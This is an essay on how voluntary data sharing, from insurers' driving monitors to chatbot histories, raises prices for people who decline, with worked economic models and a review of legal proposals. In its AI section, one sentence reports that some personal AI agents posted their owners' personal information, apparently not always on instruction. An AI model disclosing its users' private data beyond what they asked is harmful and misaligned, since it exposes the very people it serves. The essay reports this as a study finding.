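# Voluntary Data Sharing with AI Systems and Its Cost to People Who Decline

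## Optional data sharing and the problem of people who decline

In voluntary data sharing, a firm offers people better terms, usually a lower price, in exchange for personal information they are free to withhold. Some of the best-known schemes are in car insurance. According to Consumer Reports' *What You're Giving Up When You Let Your Car Insurer Track You*, Nancy Proctor, a substitute teacher in the Milwaukee suburbs who commuted about four miles a day, asked her State Farm agent how to lower her premium. He suggested the company's monitoring programme, but she balked at its phone app, which would record her speed, braking, acceleration, location, driving hours and phone use at the wheel, and send all of it to the insurer.

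If Proctor had kept refusing, her car, short commute and premium would all have stayed the same that day. But as her neighbours accepted, the insurer would have learned which of them brake gently and cut their prices. The only new thing it would have known about the remaining customers is that they had declined. Proctor's reason was that she disliked being tracked, but an insurer cannot see reasons. If it took refusal as a sign of bad driving, she would have paid more because of other people's choices. She eventually gave in, and soon paid about $20 a month less. "I still think it's an invasion," she told the magazine.

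### The terms

A sharer accepts an offer like State Farm's, and a decliner refuses it. The offer to Proctor was opt-in, meaning that the insurer collects nothing until the customer agrees. Under an opt-out scheme, the firm collects data by default and stops only when the customer objects. Missing data proves little under an opt-in scheme, because people who never answered the offer look the same as people who considered it and refused. Decliners are easier to identify under an opt-out scheme, because opting out takes a deliberate act, which stands out when most people keep the default.

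Driving records matter to insurers because they are a form of verifiable disclosure, meaning information that a person can withhold but cannot fake. Reckless drivers have every reason to claim they are careful, and a log of hard stops lets the insurer tell them apart from drivers who are. Without it, the insurer has to practise pooling, which means treating people of different risk alike because it cannot tell them apart. Two drivers of the same age, with the same car and the same clean record, pay the same premium even if one of them regularly tailgates.

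Safe drivers have more to gain from monitoring, so those who share their data are probably a safer group than those who decline, even before the app changes anyone's habits. This effect is called selection, and its strength depends on the programme's terms. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) lists Allstate, GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers as insurers that raise premiums when monitoring shows poor driving, while State Farm and four others say they only give discounts. A bad driver risks little by trying State Farm's programme but could face a higher premium after trying Progressive's, so refusing Progressive's is stronger evidence of bad driving.

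Selection never sorts people cleanly by risk, because sharing also has a privacy cost. This is whatever a person would pay to avoid sharing, and it includes the effort and the dislike of being watched. *The Influence of Telematics on Customer*, an old survey by the market-research firm J.D. Power, found that shoppers who passed up Progressive's driver-monitoring programme gave two main reasons, worry about privacy and doubt about the savings. Neither reason is an admission of bad driving, but few people would admit that in a survey, and some who doubted the savings may have expected their own braking to count against them.

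### Absolute and relative penalties

People who decline to share data can be worse off in two senses. They suffer an absolute penalty if their terms are worse than they were before the scheme existed, and a relative penalty if their terms are worse than those that people who share get now.

A hypothetical insurer covers sixty drivers. Thirty are careful and cost it $800 a year each in claims, and thirty are risky and cost $1,200. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges everyone $1,000 (leaving aside overheads and profit). It then offers monitoring, and twenty of the careful drivers accept. The other ten refuse because they dislike surveillance, and all the risky drivers refuse because monitoring would reveal their risk. The insurer charges the drivers who share their data $800 and has to decide what to charge the other forty.

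| | Sharer pays | Decliner pays | Relative penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | – | $1,000 | – | – |
| Insurer keeps the old price for decliners | $800 | $1,000 | $200 | none |
| Insurer charges decliners what they cost as a group | $800 | $1,100 | $300 | $100 |

If the insurer keeps the old price for decliners, its premiums fall $4,000 short of its claims. It could cover the shortfall from profit. Monitoring could also help if drivers who know they are being watched have fewer crashes. The shortfall would disappear if each sharer's claims fell from $800 to $600. Otherwise, the decliners pay the difference through higher premiums. The ten careful decliners fare worst, since they now pay $300 a year more than their claims cost, up from $200 before the scheme.

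An insurer that charges monitored drivers $800 and unmonitored drivers $1,100 can call the higher price standard and give monitored drivers a $300 discount, or call the lower price standard and add a $300 surcharge for unmonitored drivers. The bills are the same either way, but the law sometimes treats them differently. Scott Peppet's *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), a law article that applied the economics of disclosure to personal data, describes a Connecticut car-rental firm that tracked its cars by satellite and charged customers $150 each time they stayed above 79 miles an hour for more than two minutes. The court struck down the charge as an unfair penalty. Peppet thought it quite possible that nobody would have sued if the firm had offered a discount for keeping to the limit.

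The California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026*, a bill with the same ambiguity, would let insurers set premiums from monitored driving. CalMatters' *AB 311* (2026) lists it as held in committee since August. The bill forbids insurers to "penalize, surcharge, or otherwise adversely underwrite" a driver who declines, but permits discounts for taking part if the state's insurance commissioner approves them. An insurer that wanted the $300 gap could file for the higher standard premium and the discount. The commissioner's scrutiny of the standard premium, which California law already requires, would protect drivers who decline far more than the ban on surcharges would.

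Absolute penalties are harder to detect than relative ones. Premiums rise for many reasons, such as more expensive repairs, so comparing bills from before and after the scheme began is not enough. Detecting an absolute penalty requires an estimate of what decliners would have paid without the scheme. Relative penalties are easy to observe but easier to excuse, because a decliner who keeps her old terms can be said to have lost nothing. That excuse fails when people compete for something scarce. If ten applicants want one flat and nine share verified rent records, the tenth may lose the flat even though the landlord's terms have not changed.

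### Three routes from other people's sharing to a decliner's terms

One route is inference from silence, in which the firm treats the refusal itself as evidence, as State Farm might have done with Proctor. Peppet cites Global Rainmakers, a company installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León, which expected people to volunteer for the convenience. Its chief development officer, Jeff Carter, said that "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you" than joining. The same inference can happen without technology. One of Peppet's students was dismayed to learn that a classmate was telling every interviewer that she did not plan to have children in the next five years. The other women now had to say something similar or let employers draw their own conclusions.

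People who decline can also be harmed by predictions based on other people's data. An insurer might learn from the drivers who share their records that owners of a certain car in a certain district brake hard. It could then charge all such owners more, including those who never shared anything. Economists call this a data externality, an effect of one person's sharing on someone who did not agree to it. It can happen whether or not someone refused to share, and some of those affected may never have been asked. It can also benefit them, if people who resemble them turn out to drive well.

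Finally, a firm can worsen its refusal offer, the terms it gives people who do not consent, simply to push people into sharing. In the example of the sixty drivers, decliners cost $1,100 each. If an insurer charged them $1,200, the extra $100 would not reflect any belief about their driving. How much it could add would depend on whether they could switch to another insurer.

The routes call for different evidence and different rules. For instance, a law against drawing conclusions from a person's refusal to share data would not restrict predictions based on sharers' data.

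### Peppet's diagnosis

Economists worked out the argument about silence around 1980 by considering sellers. A seller who can prove that her goods are excellent will do so. Buyers then think less of the goods of sellers who stay silent, which gives the next-best seller a reason to offer proof too. Peppet credits the word "unraveling" to the economist Kip Viscusi, who used it in 1978, and the general result to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who reached it independently a few years later. Applied to personal data, unraveling is the step-by-step process in which people with good data share it, the rest are judged worse for staying silent, and more of them share in turn. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had already seen that this could undo privacy, but Peppet complained that privacy lawyers, including Posner, had treated the point as a theoretical curiosity.

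Peppet thought cheap sensors and digital records had made the problem a practical one. Privacy law at the time focused on what the legal scholar Daniel Solove called the digital dossier, the file that companies assemble about a person without asking. Peppet contrasted it with the "personal prospectus", a collection of verified records that a person holds and can show to others, such as driving logs, medical tests, bank statements and landlord references. The usual remedy for the dossier was to give people more control over their information, but this does not help with the prospectus, because an insurer or employer can press people to open the records they control. The standard codes of fair information practice require notice, security and informed consent, but they leave a person free to disclose, and so leave others free to draw conclusions when she does not.

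Peppet concluded from this that disclosure can be informed and formally voluntary and still harm privacy, which is his most contested claim. He called this "coerced disclosure" and admitted that the harm is hard to state exactly. Critics could answer that a bad driver has no right to hide among good ones at their expense. The economist George Stigler had argued similarly in 1980 that when differences between people become harder to measure, income moves from some members of the group to others. In the example above, pooling costs every careful driver $200 a year, and it is not obvious why they should keep paying it. This is a good objection to protecting the risky drivers, but it doesn't apply to the ten careful drivers who decline, since they are only keeping their movements private.

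Peppet's article offered little evidence. Progressive's programme had enrolled roughly ten thousand customers when he wrote, and he gave no figures for what decliners paid. He asked how long it would take before people were penalised for refusing, and expected unravelling to be slow and uneven. The article mattered more for its account of the problem. In a February 2012 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Frank Pasquale wrote that it left lawyers unable to rely on "notice and consent", the model in which a firm discloses its practices and the customer agrees. He added that the model assumes job applicants and patients can bargain over privacy, which they rarely do. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review in the Yale Law Journal, similarly criticises treating privacy as a personal choice, as though people were isolated from one another. Peppet himself looked to limits on how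 firms may use information, but he foresaw that these would be politically difficult because consumers with good records would oppose those without.

The Piedmont Exedra's *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data* covers the hearings on the California bill. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon argued that people should be able to use their driving data as they wish. Becca Cramer, speaking for the advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, objected that car insurance is compulsory and that nobody should have to choose between privacy and affording it. Which argument is stronger depends largely on the standard premium. If it stays the same, the offer adds an option and Cabaldon has the better argument. If it rises to pay for the discounts, drivers can no longer keep their data private at the old price, and Cramer's charge of compulsion is hard to answer.

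### What people share with AI, and why car insurance is the precedent

People now tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and quarrels, which no car could record, and several of these services keep a memory from one conversation to the next. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the companion app Replika, covers identifying details, preferences and personal experiences. Some users also run a personal AI agent, a system that holds their data and acts or answers others on their behalf. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), about a third of 10,659 agents had posted personal information about their owners, and the pattern of the posts suggests that not all of this was on instruction. An agent that can answer an insurer's questions in seconds is close to the personal prospectus that Peppet imagined. He had already asked whether to introduce "privacy agents" in the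 subtitle of *Privacy & the Personal Prospectus* (2012).

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a hypothetical man who mentions to a chatbot that he has terminal cancer, then applies for life insurance. The insurer's AI system has access to the chatbot's model or memory and recommends rejecting him, though nobody has read the conversation. If he had told the chatbot nothing, he would have got the policy. Silence would have protected him because insurers don't expect to see applicants' chats. If healthy applicants began sharing theirs for a discount, his silence would start to count against him.

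No market in chat histories has yet run long enough to show whether that would happen, but car insurers have run monitoring programmes since the 1990s, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *What Information Do Auto Insurers Use in Telematics Programs* (2021). These programmes use telematics, which records how people drive through a plug-in device, phone app or built-in system. They suit the question unusually well because monitored and unmonitored customers buy the same product from the same company, the cost of refusing can be measured in dollars, and the insurer later learns from claims who was the safer driver. Telematics also extended an existing practice. The Society of Actuaries' *UBI and Telematics* (2025) notes that insurers had long priced policies by yearly mileage, driving record and type of use.

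The precedent is weaker for AI chat histories, which differ from braking-sensor data. A chat history is easier to slant in its owner's favor than a log of hard stops, because the owner writes half of it and can do so with a reader in mind. It also contains information about far more than one risk, so a refusal to share it could interest a landlord or an employer as much as an insurer.

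## The unravelling argument and the conditions it needs

An insurer can reasonably hold a refusal against a driver only if the refusal is evidence of how she drives. Peppet uses an example from the economics of takeover bids, the sale of a crate of oranges, to explain why it might be. The buyer cannot open the crate before he pays, because the fruit would rot on the journey. He will count the oranges on delivery, and the seller faces stiff penalties for lying about the number, but she has no duty to state it. Everyone knows that the crate can hold at most a hundred.

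A seller with a full crate of a hundred oranges states the number, because buyers would otherwise assume she had fewer and pay less. A silent seller can then have at most ninety-nine. So the seller with ninety-nine discloses too, then the seller with ninety-eight, and so on down to the seller with one, whose silence would now reveal how few she has. Nobody is forced to disclose, but sellers with poorly filled crates would have been better off if everyone had stayed silent.

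### From oranges to a theorem

The argument grew out of work on used cars. George Akerlof argued in 1970 that when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they offer a middling price, and the owners of good cars keep them. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered an alternative, in which owners of better-than-average goods certify them instead of leaving the market. His examples came from labour markets, where employers cannot see a worker's ability. The best workers certify their ability first, and the process "unravels from the top down".

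Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers the seller with the most reason to mislead, a monopolist whose customers buy from him only once. Suppose he sells a box that could hold anything from no apples to a hundred. If he says that it holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what he has disclosed, so he does best to disclose everything. They can reason this way without any experience of the seller, as long as they understand who would profit from being vague. Similarly, if a driver proved only that she drives under 10,000 miles a year, an insurer that reasoned like these buyers would charge her as if she drove 9,999.

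Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, turned the idea into a general theorem. A salesman knows several facts about his product. He can report each one precisely, vaguely or not at all, but not falsely. The buyer uses his report to judge the product and decide how much to buy, and he earns more when she buys more. Milgrom looked for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies that neither side would want to change alone. In one equilibrium, the buyer ignores whatever the salesman says, so he tells her nothing useful. Milgrom ruled out such cases because he thought it unreasonable to expect a buyer to disregard precise evidence. In every remaining equilibrium, the salesman discloses everything that matters to her decision.

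The proof carries over to drivers. Suppose that showing a driving record costs nothing and that an insurer's premiums add up to its claims. Any driver can show her record and pay exactly what she costs the insurer, so no driver will pay more than that. Since the premiums must still cover the claims, no driver can pay less either. Every driver therefore pays her own cost, and a driver who hides her record gains nothing by it.

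Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he reported. A driver who could choose which four weeks of her record to show an insurer would be in much the same position as the salesman.

Both economists were writing about firms. Grossman wanted to know what a law forcing sellers to describe their goods would add to a law against lying. In his model, it adds very little if buyers are realistic, because their suspicion already leads sellers to disclose the truth. This was reassuring for shoppers, but with personal data the shopper has something to hide and the firm is suspicious, so the same result is bad for her.

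### An insurer and its drivers

An insurer covers drivers whose expected claims are spread evenly from $200 to $1,800 a year. Before monitoring begins, everyone pays the average, $1,000. The insurer then lets any driver share a record that reveals her exact expected claims. Drivers who share pay their own expected claims, and drivers who decline pay the average for all who decline. Sharing has a privacy cost of k dollars, the same for everyone.

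Competition would produce these premiums if insurers had no overheads. The theorem requires every group to include someone who gains by being distinguished from the rest. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) shows how much changes when nobody does, for instance because a single insurer can charge each customer the most she would pay.

Suppose first that k is zero. Every driver who costs less than $1,000 shares. The decliners now cost $1,400 on average, so an insurer that still charges them $1,000 loses $400 on each. At the next renewal it charges them $1,400, and drivers who cost between $1,000 and $1,400 find it cheaper to share. The price for the remaining decliners rises to $1,600, then $1,700, then $1,750. The gap between their price and $1,800 halves each round, so after ten rounds they pay $1,799. An insurer that foresaw this could charge decliners $1,800 from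 the start, with the same result.

With a positive k, a driver shares only if her own cost plus k is less than the decliners' price. The process stops at a driver whose cost is t and who finds the two options equally expensive. Everyone who costs less than t shares. The decliners range from t to $1,800, so on average they cost halfway between the two:

t + k = (t + 1,800) / 2

Solving for t gives the stopping point:

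t = 1,800 − 2k

People who decline therefore pay $1,800 − k. If k is $100, their price rises from $1,000 to $1,350, then to $1,525, then to $1,612.50, and eventually settles at $1,700.

| Privacy cost k | Stopping point t | Drivers who share | Decliners pay | Privacy costs, averaged over all drivers | Drivers worse off than under pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,800 | 100% | $1,800 (nobody left) | $0 | 50% |
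| $100 | $1,600 | 87.5% | $1,700 | $87.50 | 56% |
| $400 | $1,000 | 50% | $1,400 | $200 | 75% |
| $800 | $200 | none | $1,000 | $0 | none |

The average premium is $1,000 in every row because premiums have to match claims and nobody's claims have changed. When k is $100, for example, 87.5% of drivers pay an average of $900 and the other 12.5% pay $1,700, for an overall average of $1,000. The records only move money from riskier drivers to safer ones. Sharers also bear privacy costs, which are a pure loss because nobody receives them. The total loss is greatest when k is $400 and half the drivers share. It is smaller when k is lower, and it is zero when k is so high that everyone refuses to share.

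The last column includes many people who accepted the offer. When k is $100, a driver who costs the insurer $1,300 a year shares her data, pays $1,300 and puts up with $100 worth of intrusion. She is $300 better off than if she had refused and paid $1,700, but $400 worse off than before the scheme, when she paid $1,000. Of the 56% of drivers who lose from the scheme, fewer than a quarter are decliners. The insurer could truthfully announce that seven in eight customers had signed up, although half of those who signed up would prefer that the scheme had never existed.

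Online shopping can produce the same pattern. *The Source of Data Value* (2026) models a market in which the price for anonymous buyers can rise once some shoppers identify themselves. Others then do the same, because the personalised price is lower than the new anonymous price, though higher than what they originally paid.

Making data sharing easier also raises the premium for drivers who still decline. They pay 1,800 − k, so if an insurer lowers k by making monitoring less of a nuisance, say by replacing a plug-in device with a phone app, their premium rises by the same amount. Lowering k from $400 to $100 cuts the share of drivers who decline from half to one in eight, but raises the absolute penalty for each remaining decliner from $400 to $700.

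Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, had already concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is good for society, and that the best policy is to subsidise sales made without disclosure. In the example with k at $100, a subsidy of about $700 on every unmonitored policy, funded by an equal levy on all drivers, would be enough to stop anyone sharing. Everyone would again pay $1,000, and nobody would bear a privacy cost. Jovanovic warned that his results "seem to depend on special features of the model", in particular the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

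### If monitoring changes how people drive

The case for that subsidy assumes, as the example does, that monitoring doesn't change anyone's claims. Peppet's article opens with Tom Goodwin, a Progressive customer with a monitor in his car, who told a reporter, "Since I know I'm being watched, I'm on my best behavior." Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay for the damage. Monitoring can reduce it only if the driver knows about the monitoring, which Peppet counts as an advantage of voluntary disclosure over files that companies compile in secret.

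If monitoring makes people drive more safely, it cuts each sharer's claims by, say, m dollars. If competition passes that saving on to her, sharing has a net cost of k − m, and the stopping point becomes 1,800 − 2(k − m). With k at $100 and m at $60, 95% of drivers share. Average premiums fall by $57, less than the average privacy cost of $95. The remaining decliners pay $1,760, so other people's safer driving has left them worse off. If m were $150, everyone would share and the average driver would come out $50 ahead, although the riskiest would still be much worse off than under pooling.

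A monitoring scheme therefore saves money only if the drop in claims is larger than the privacy cost. Economists have since estimated both from one insurer's records. The example also leaves out a benefit of monitoring, which is that safer drivers hit fewer pedestrians and other motorists.

### When sharing costs something

In this example, any positive k stops the process short of the top, and economists used to treat that as a general rule. The process stops exactly when k is larger than what the next driver would save by leaving the decliners. Because the drivers are evenly spread, this saving shrinks as the group of decliners shrinks, from $400 at t = $1,000 to $100 at t = $1,600, and it eventually falls below any positive k.

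Under some other distributions, a privacy cost doesn't stop unravelling. Suppose drivers become rarer at higher costs, with no upper limit, and those above any given level cost $300 more than that level on average. The lowest-cost driver who still declines then saves $300 by sharing, however few decliners are left. A privacy cost of $100 never stops the process, so everyone ends up sharing and bearing that cost. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) prove more generally, in *Random Disclosure Costs*, that unravelling can continue despite a positive disclosure cost when very bad outcomes are frequent. They call it a common mistake to say that disclosure costs imply silence.

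*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes the opposite case. People know each other's situation only as of some past date, and the hidden trait is the age of that information. The difference in value between one age and the next shrinks as the information gets older, so any positive cost of certifying the age leaves the oldest ages undisclosed. The consequences of declining therefore depend on who else declines, and a few very bad drivers in the group can make refusal expensive for all the others.

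Peppet did not expect the difficulty of proving information to protect privacy for long. He cites a study of eBay Motors by the economist Gregory Lewis, in which sellers routinely posted photographs of a car's bodywork, because photographs are easy to take and the buyer can check them when collecting the car. Buyers took a missing photograph as a sign of a dent. Sellers often left out information that was harder to convey. Peppet reasoned that sensors would make more and more personal information as easy to prove as the condition of a car's bodywork. Sensors do make it easier to produce a record, but k also includes the dislike of being watched, which a better sensor does not reduce and may increase if it records more.

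### When silence has an innocent explanation

A seller who does not know how many oranges are in her crate cannot prove her ignorance. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses a similar idea to explain why company managers withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price if released. If investors cannot tell whether a manager has no forecast or a bad one, he can withhold a bad one and appear uninformed.

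In the insurer example with k set to zero, suppose that one driver in nine has no record to show, perhaps because she has no smartphone. These drivers come from every level of risk, so they cost $1,000 on average. The process now stops at $1,400 instead of $1,800. At that point, the quarter of drivers with records who cost more than $1,400 are hiding them. They make up two ninths of all drivers and cost $1,600 on average. Together with the ninth who have no records, they average $1,400, so nobody has a reason to change their choice. Each driver without a record therefore lets two drivers with bad records hide them. Her own premium has gone up by $400, although she never refused to share anything.

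Peppet thought that pleading ignorance would rarely help individuals, because an insurer, for example, knows that you know how fast you drive. But unravelling depends on records that someone else can check, and a person can know her own habits without having such a record. Peppet is right that a monitoring programme creates one for anyone who enrols, so only people who cannot enrol can say they have no record. That claim is easier to believe when the data are chat histories, because many people have never used a chatbot.

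Drivers may also be unsure how they compare with others. In the extreme case where no driver had any idea of her own risk, careful drivers would be no more likely to share than reckless ones. Refusal would then be unrelated to how people drive, so decliners would still cost $1,000 on average.

If one driver in nine has a record but refuses on principle to show it at any price, the arithmetic is the same and decliners pay $1,400. If one in four refuses, they pay about $1,267. The more people refuse for reasons unrelated to risk, the less every decliner pays, including risky drivers who decline to hide their records. Careful drivers benefit much less than risky ones. When one driver in nine refuses on principle, a refuser who costs $400 a year to insure still pays $1,000 more than that, and she has no way to show that her reason for refusing differs from a bad driver's.

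Refusals of this kind do happen. When Peppet wrote, more than seven hundred American colleges had made it optional to submit scores from the SAT, a standard admissions test. In theory, every applicant except the lowest scorers should have submitted theirs. He cites a study of roughly 3,000 applicants, which found that the best scorers did but many in the middle did not. Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold respectable scores. The researchers guessed that a shared view of the test as biased had made withholding acceptable. Posner gives clothing as an example of a norm that makes withholding acceptable. Good-looking people could show off their looks by going naked, which would make those who stayed dressed look as if they had something to hide, but everyone gets dressed anyway.

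Peppet doubted that norms would hold where information is worth money, and thought they worked better against gossip. The test scores are a difficult case for his view, because a good score is worth a great deal to an applicant.

Bertomeu and colleagues show that costs, missing records and principled refusals are all versions of one problem, in which each person has her own cost of disclosing and the audience cannot see it. A cost that is the same for everyone leads to the stopping point in the example, and a cost that is zero for some and infinite for others leads to the result with drivers who have no record. Most real groups are somewhere in between, which explains why people sometimes volunteer bad news, as a single known cost does not. Someone who hardly minds disclosing will share even a mediocre record, because that is still better than being lumped together with the silent. When Bertomeu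 and colleagues tested the idea on forecasts that company managers published, they found many disappointing ones and estimated that the costs were high on average and varied a great deal. Drivers probably differ at least as much in how much they mind being watched.

Their framework also allows the cost of sharing data to be correlated with the hidden trait. If careful drivers tended to be private people, decliners would be safer than the example suggests, and a refusal might even be a good sign. If reckless drivers had more to hide from the police or a spouse, refusal would be a worse sign than the insurer's pricing alone would make it. Theory cannot settle which is true, so insurers have to find out from claims.

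### When records can be faked

If any driver could produce a record showing that she costs $200, every driver would. The insurer would learn nothing from the records and would go back to charging everyone $1,000. Posner listed this as an exception in a 1998 dictionary entry on privacy, where he wrote that discrediting facts would come out unless the signal was "easily faked". Even if only some drivers fake their records, an insurer that suspects some of the good records has to discount the rest.

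Grossman found that a warranty can substitute for proof when sellers cannot prove their claims in advance. A carmaker may be unable to show that its cars are well built, but everyone can see whether one breaks down, and a promise to pay for breakdowns costs little if few cars will break down. Buyers therefore suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty, just as they suspect one who won't say how many apples are in the box.

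Drivers can similarly signal their risk through the deductible they choose, which is the part of each claim that the policyholder pays herself. A high deductible costs little to someone who seldom crashes, and in the insurance models that Milgrom cites, the riskiest customers buy the fullest cover. An insurer can therefore learn about risk without tracking anybody. But it can still infer risk from a refusal, so a careful driver who wants full cover because she could not afford a repair bill looks like a risky one.

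### When nobody acts on the inference

The rounds in the example begin because the insurer notices that its decliners have become expensive. If it kept charging them $1,000, everyone who costs less than that would share, and the unravelling would stop there. But the insurer would then lose $400 a year on each decliner, which gives it a strong reason to notice.

Ordinary buyers are less alert to missing information. Peppet describes Alan Mathios's study of salad dressing labels before and after a 1990 law required American food companies to print nutritional information. Before the law, low-fat dressings had labels and fattier ones did not, yet shoppers' suspicion did not push the makers of fattier dressings to add them. One explanation is that fat content has no obvious upper limit, so shoppers who want to assume the worst don't know what the worst is. Most hospitals did not publish evaluations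 of their quality, apparently because patients assume their own doctors are above average. Restaurants seldom displayed their health reports until the law required it, and diners seem not to have known the reports existed.

In all of these cases the uninformed side is the public. Insurers, banks and large employers, by contrast, have claims data and staff whose job is to draw such conclusions. Peppet therefore suspected that firms would be able to unravel their customers' privacy while keeping much of their own.

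The law can also ban asking for information, disclosing it or using it. A ban on asking does little, because unravelling starts with people who volunteer, like the job applicant who told interviewers that she planned no children. A ban on disclosure can work. American banks may not publicise the results of their official examinations, because healthy banks would do so at once and depositors would abandon the others. But few people would accept a similar rule on what they may say about themselves. A ban on using information leaves people free to disclose it but removes the reward for doing so. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops American health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, so a customer with an excellent result cannot lower her premium by showing it. Ali and colleagues trace the Act to the worry that people given the chance to disclose their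 results would end up compelled to.

A narrower rule would let firms use the data people share but forbid them to hold a refusal against anyone. Judges in American criminal courts similarly tell jurors to conclude nothing from a defendant's decision not to testify. Jurors lose nothing by obeying, but an insurer that ignores a refusal still has to pay the refuser's claims. Suppose k is zero and the insurer must treat decliners as average drivers. The half of its customers who cost less than $1,000 share their records and pay their own cost, while the other half pay $1,000 and cost $1,400 on average. This leaves the insurer $200 short per customer. If it adds $200 to every premium to make up the difference, decliners pay $1,200. That is far less than $1,800 but still $200 more than they paid before the scheme, even though the insurer has concluded nothing from anyone's refusal.

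## Market models of what firms offer to people who refuse

A firm with few rivals can set harsh terms for people who refuse to share data, so the right to refuse protects people only to the extent that those terms are acceptable.

Consent laws rest on the argument that any data collection a firm and a customer agree on must benefit both, because the firm won't collect data unless it profits and the customer won't agree unless she gains. Strausz (2025), in *Consumer Consent Regulation*, points out that this argument assumes a customer who refuses gets the terms she would have had if the firm could not collect data. The firm usually has no reason to offer her those terms.

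### A yes that shows no gain

As a numerical example of Strausz's model, suppose one firm sells software that costs nothing to copy. Its hundred customers value the software at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. Without data about them, the firm earns the most by charging $50. Fifty customers buy, paying $2,500 in total for software worth $3,750 to them, so they gain $1,250.

Now suppose the firm could use personal data to learn exactly what each customer would pay, but needs her consent to collect the data. It announces that it will sell only to people who consent, and that it will charge each of them the most she would pay. A customer who refuses gets nothing, and one who consents gets software worth exactly what she pays. Consenting leaves her no worse off than refusing, so everyone consents. The firm takes in $5,000, and the customers lose the $1,250 they used to gain. All hundred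 consented freely, but the fifty who used to buy at $50 are worse off.

A law that forced the firm to serve people who refuse would change nothing if the firm could charge them $1,000 or give them a version too clumsy to use. Strausz compares the firm to banks that reject loan applicants who won't let them see a credit report. The comparison is loose because a bank may lose its money if it lends without that information, but the software firm loses nothing by selling to someone it knows nothing about.

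The model could also explain the "privacy paradox", the finding that people who say they value privacy give up their data for very little. A firm that can make refusal bad enough doesn't need to pay for consent. People may therefore accept a small sum because their alternative is poor rather than because they care little about privacy.

Strausz proposes capping the price for people who refuse at what the firm would charge without data. With a $50 cap, customers who value the software at more than $50 refuse and pay $50, as before. The others consent and pay exactly what the software is worth to them, so they gain nothing. The firm takes in $3,750, and nobody is worse off than before data collection. But the regulator has to know the $50 figure. If it sets the cap at $70, everyone who used to buy pays more. Guessing too low does less harm, since any cap between about $29 and $50 leaves the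 firm and every customer at least as well off as before.

California's privacy law is less demanding and permits different prices if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the data. Strausz interprets a reasonable offer as one that would still be the firm's best choice once it saw who had refused. A price of $100 passes this test because everyone who values the software at less than $100 consents, so anyone who refuses values it at $100.

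Strausz also claims, mistakenly, that no other price passes. If the refusal price is $50, the people who refuse would pay amounts spread evenly from $50 to $100. Raising the price to $60 would lose one in five of them and reduce average revenue across the original group from $50 to $48 per person, so $50 remains the firm's best choice. The same reasoning works for any price between $50 and $100. His practical conclusion still holds, because the firm chooses among the reasonable offers and $100 is the most profitable.

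### When refusing takes effort

The moderate prices stop being stable if refusing takes even a little effort. *Ducking Data Collection* (Anderson, Larson and Urbano 2019), an early conference paper, models two firms in separate markets. For example, a bank learns from a customer's account the most she would pay for a piece of software and sells that information to the software firm. If the software firm has her data, it charges her that amount. Otherwise, it charges a uniform price. She can opt out of the data sale, but doing so is a minor nuisance.

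Suppose the nuisance of opting out is equivalent to losing $1, and customers expect the uniform price to be $50. Only those who value the software at more than $51 opt out, so the software firm can charge $51 without losing any of them. But if customers expect $51, only those who value it at more than $52 opt out, and the firm can charge $52. This continues until the uniform price is close to $100 and nobody opts out, even though the nuisance is equivalent to only $1. Customers gain nothing from the software, whereas a ban on selling data would have left them the $1,250.

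The process stops earlier if the bank's data are patchy, because some customers then stay hidden by luck, including people with modest values whom the software firm doesn't want to lose. If the data reveal the values of only a fraction *a* of the bank's customers, the uniform price settles at $100 / (2 − *a*), or about $67 when *a* is one half. Customers are then no better off, and sometimes worse off, than if they had no right to opt out. Without that right, they can hide only by avoiding the bank, so the bank may have to lower its own price to win them.

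The result reverses under an opt-in rule, where sharing takes a small effort. People who value the software at slightly less than the uniform price don't bother to share, so they are among the firm's hidden customers, and the firm lowers its price to reach them. In an example where customers' values sometimes change between the two purchases, an opt-in rule leads to a uniform price of $50, and half of the customers share. With an opt-out rule, the price goes to $100 and the bank sells everyone's data.

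These results depend on customers knowing what they would pay for the software when they decide whether to hide. If they find out only later, the hidden customers are no different from anyone else, and the uniform price stays at $50. Customers can then gain from data sales, because the bank cuts its own price to attract people whose data it can sell.

### When refusal reveals nothing

Rhodes and Zhou (2025), in *Personalization and Privacy Choice*, also assume that people choose before they know their tastes, as when someone accepts tracking on a news site months before she shops for a sofa. People who dislike tracking refuse and the rest share, so firms can't infer from a refusal what a shopper would pay. The price for people who refuse still rises as more people share. In this model, however, sharers can always buy at the public list price, so firms can use their data only to offer personal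 discounts from that price.

In the software example with one seller, a rise in the list price from $50 to $51 costs the firm almost nothing among anonymous customers, because $50 was already the best price for them. It also brings in another dollar from nearly every sharer who used to pay $50. The more sharers there are, the further the firm wants to go. If a fraction *s* of customers share, its best list price is $100 / (2 − *s*):

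| Customers who share | List price |
|---|---|
| None | $50 |
| Half | $67 |
| 80% | $83 |
| All | $100 |

Anderson and colleagues reach the same formula with patchy data, but the hidden customers in their model include the people who value the software most, while the hidden customers here are typical of everyone. The price alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a firm has inferred anything from refusal.

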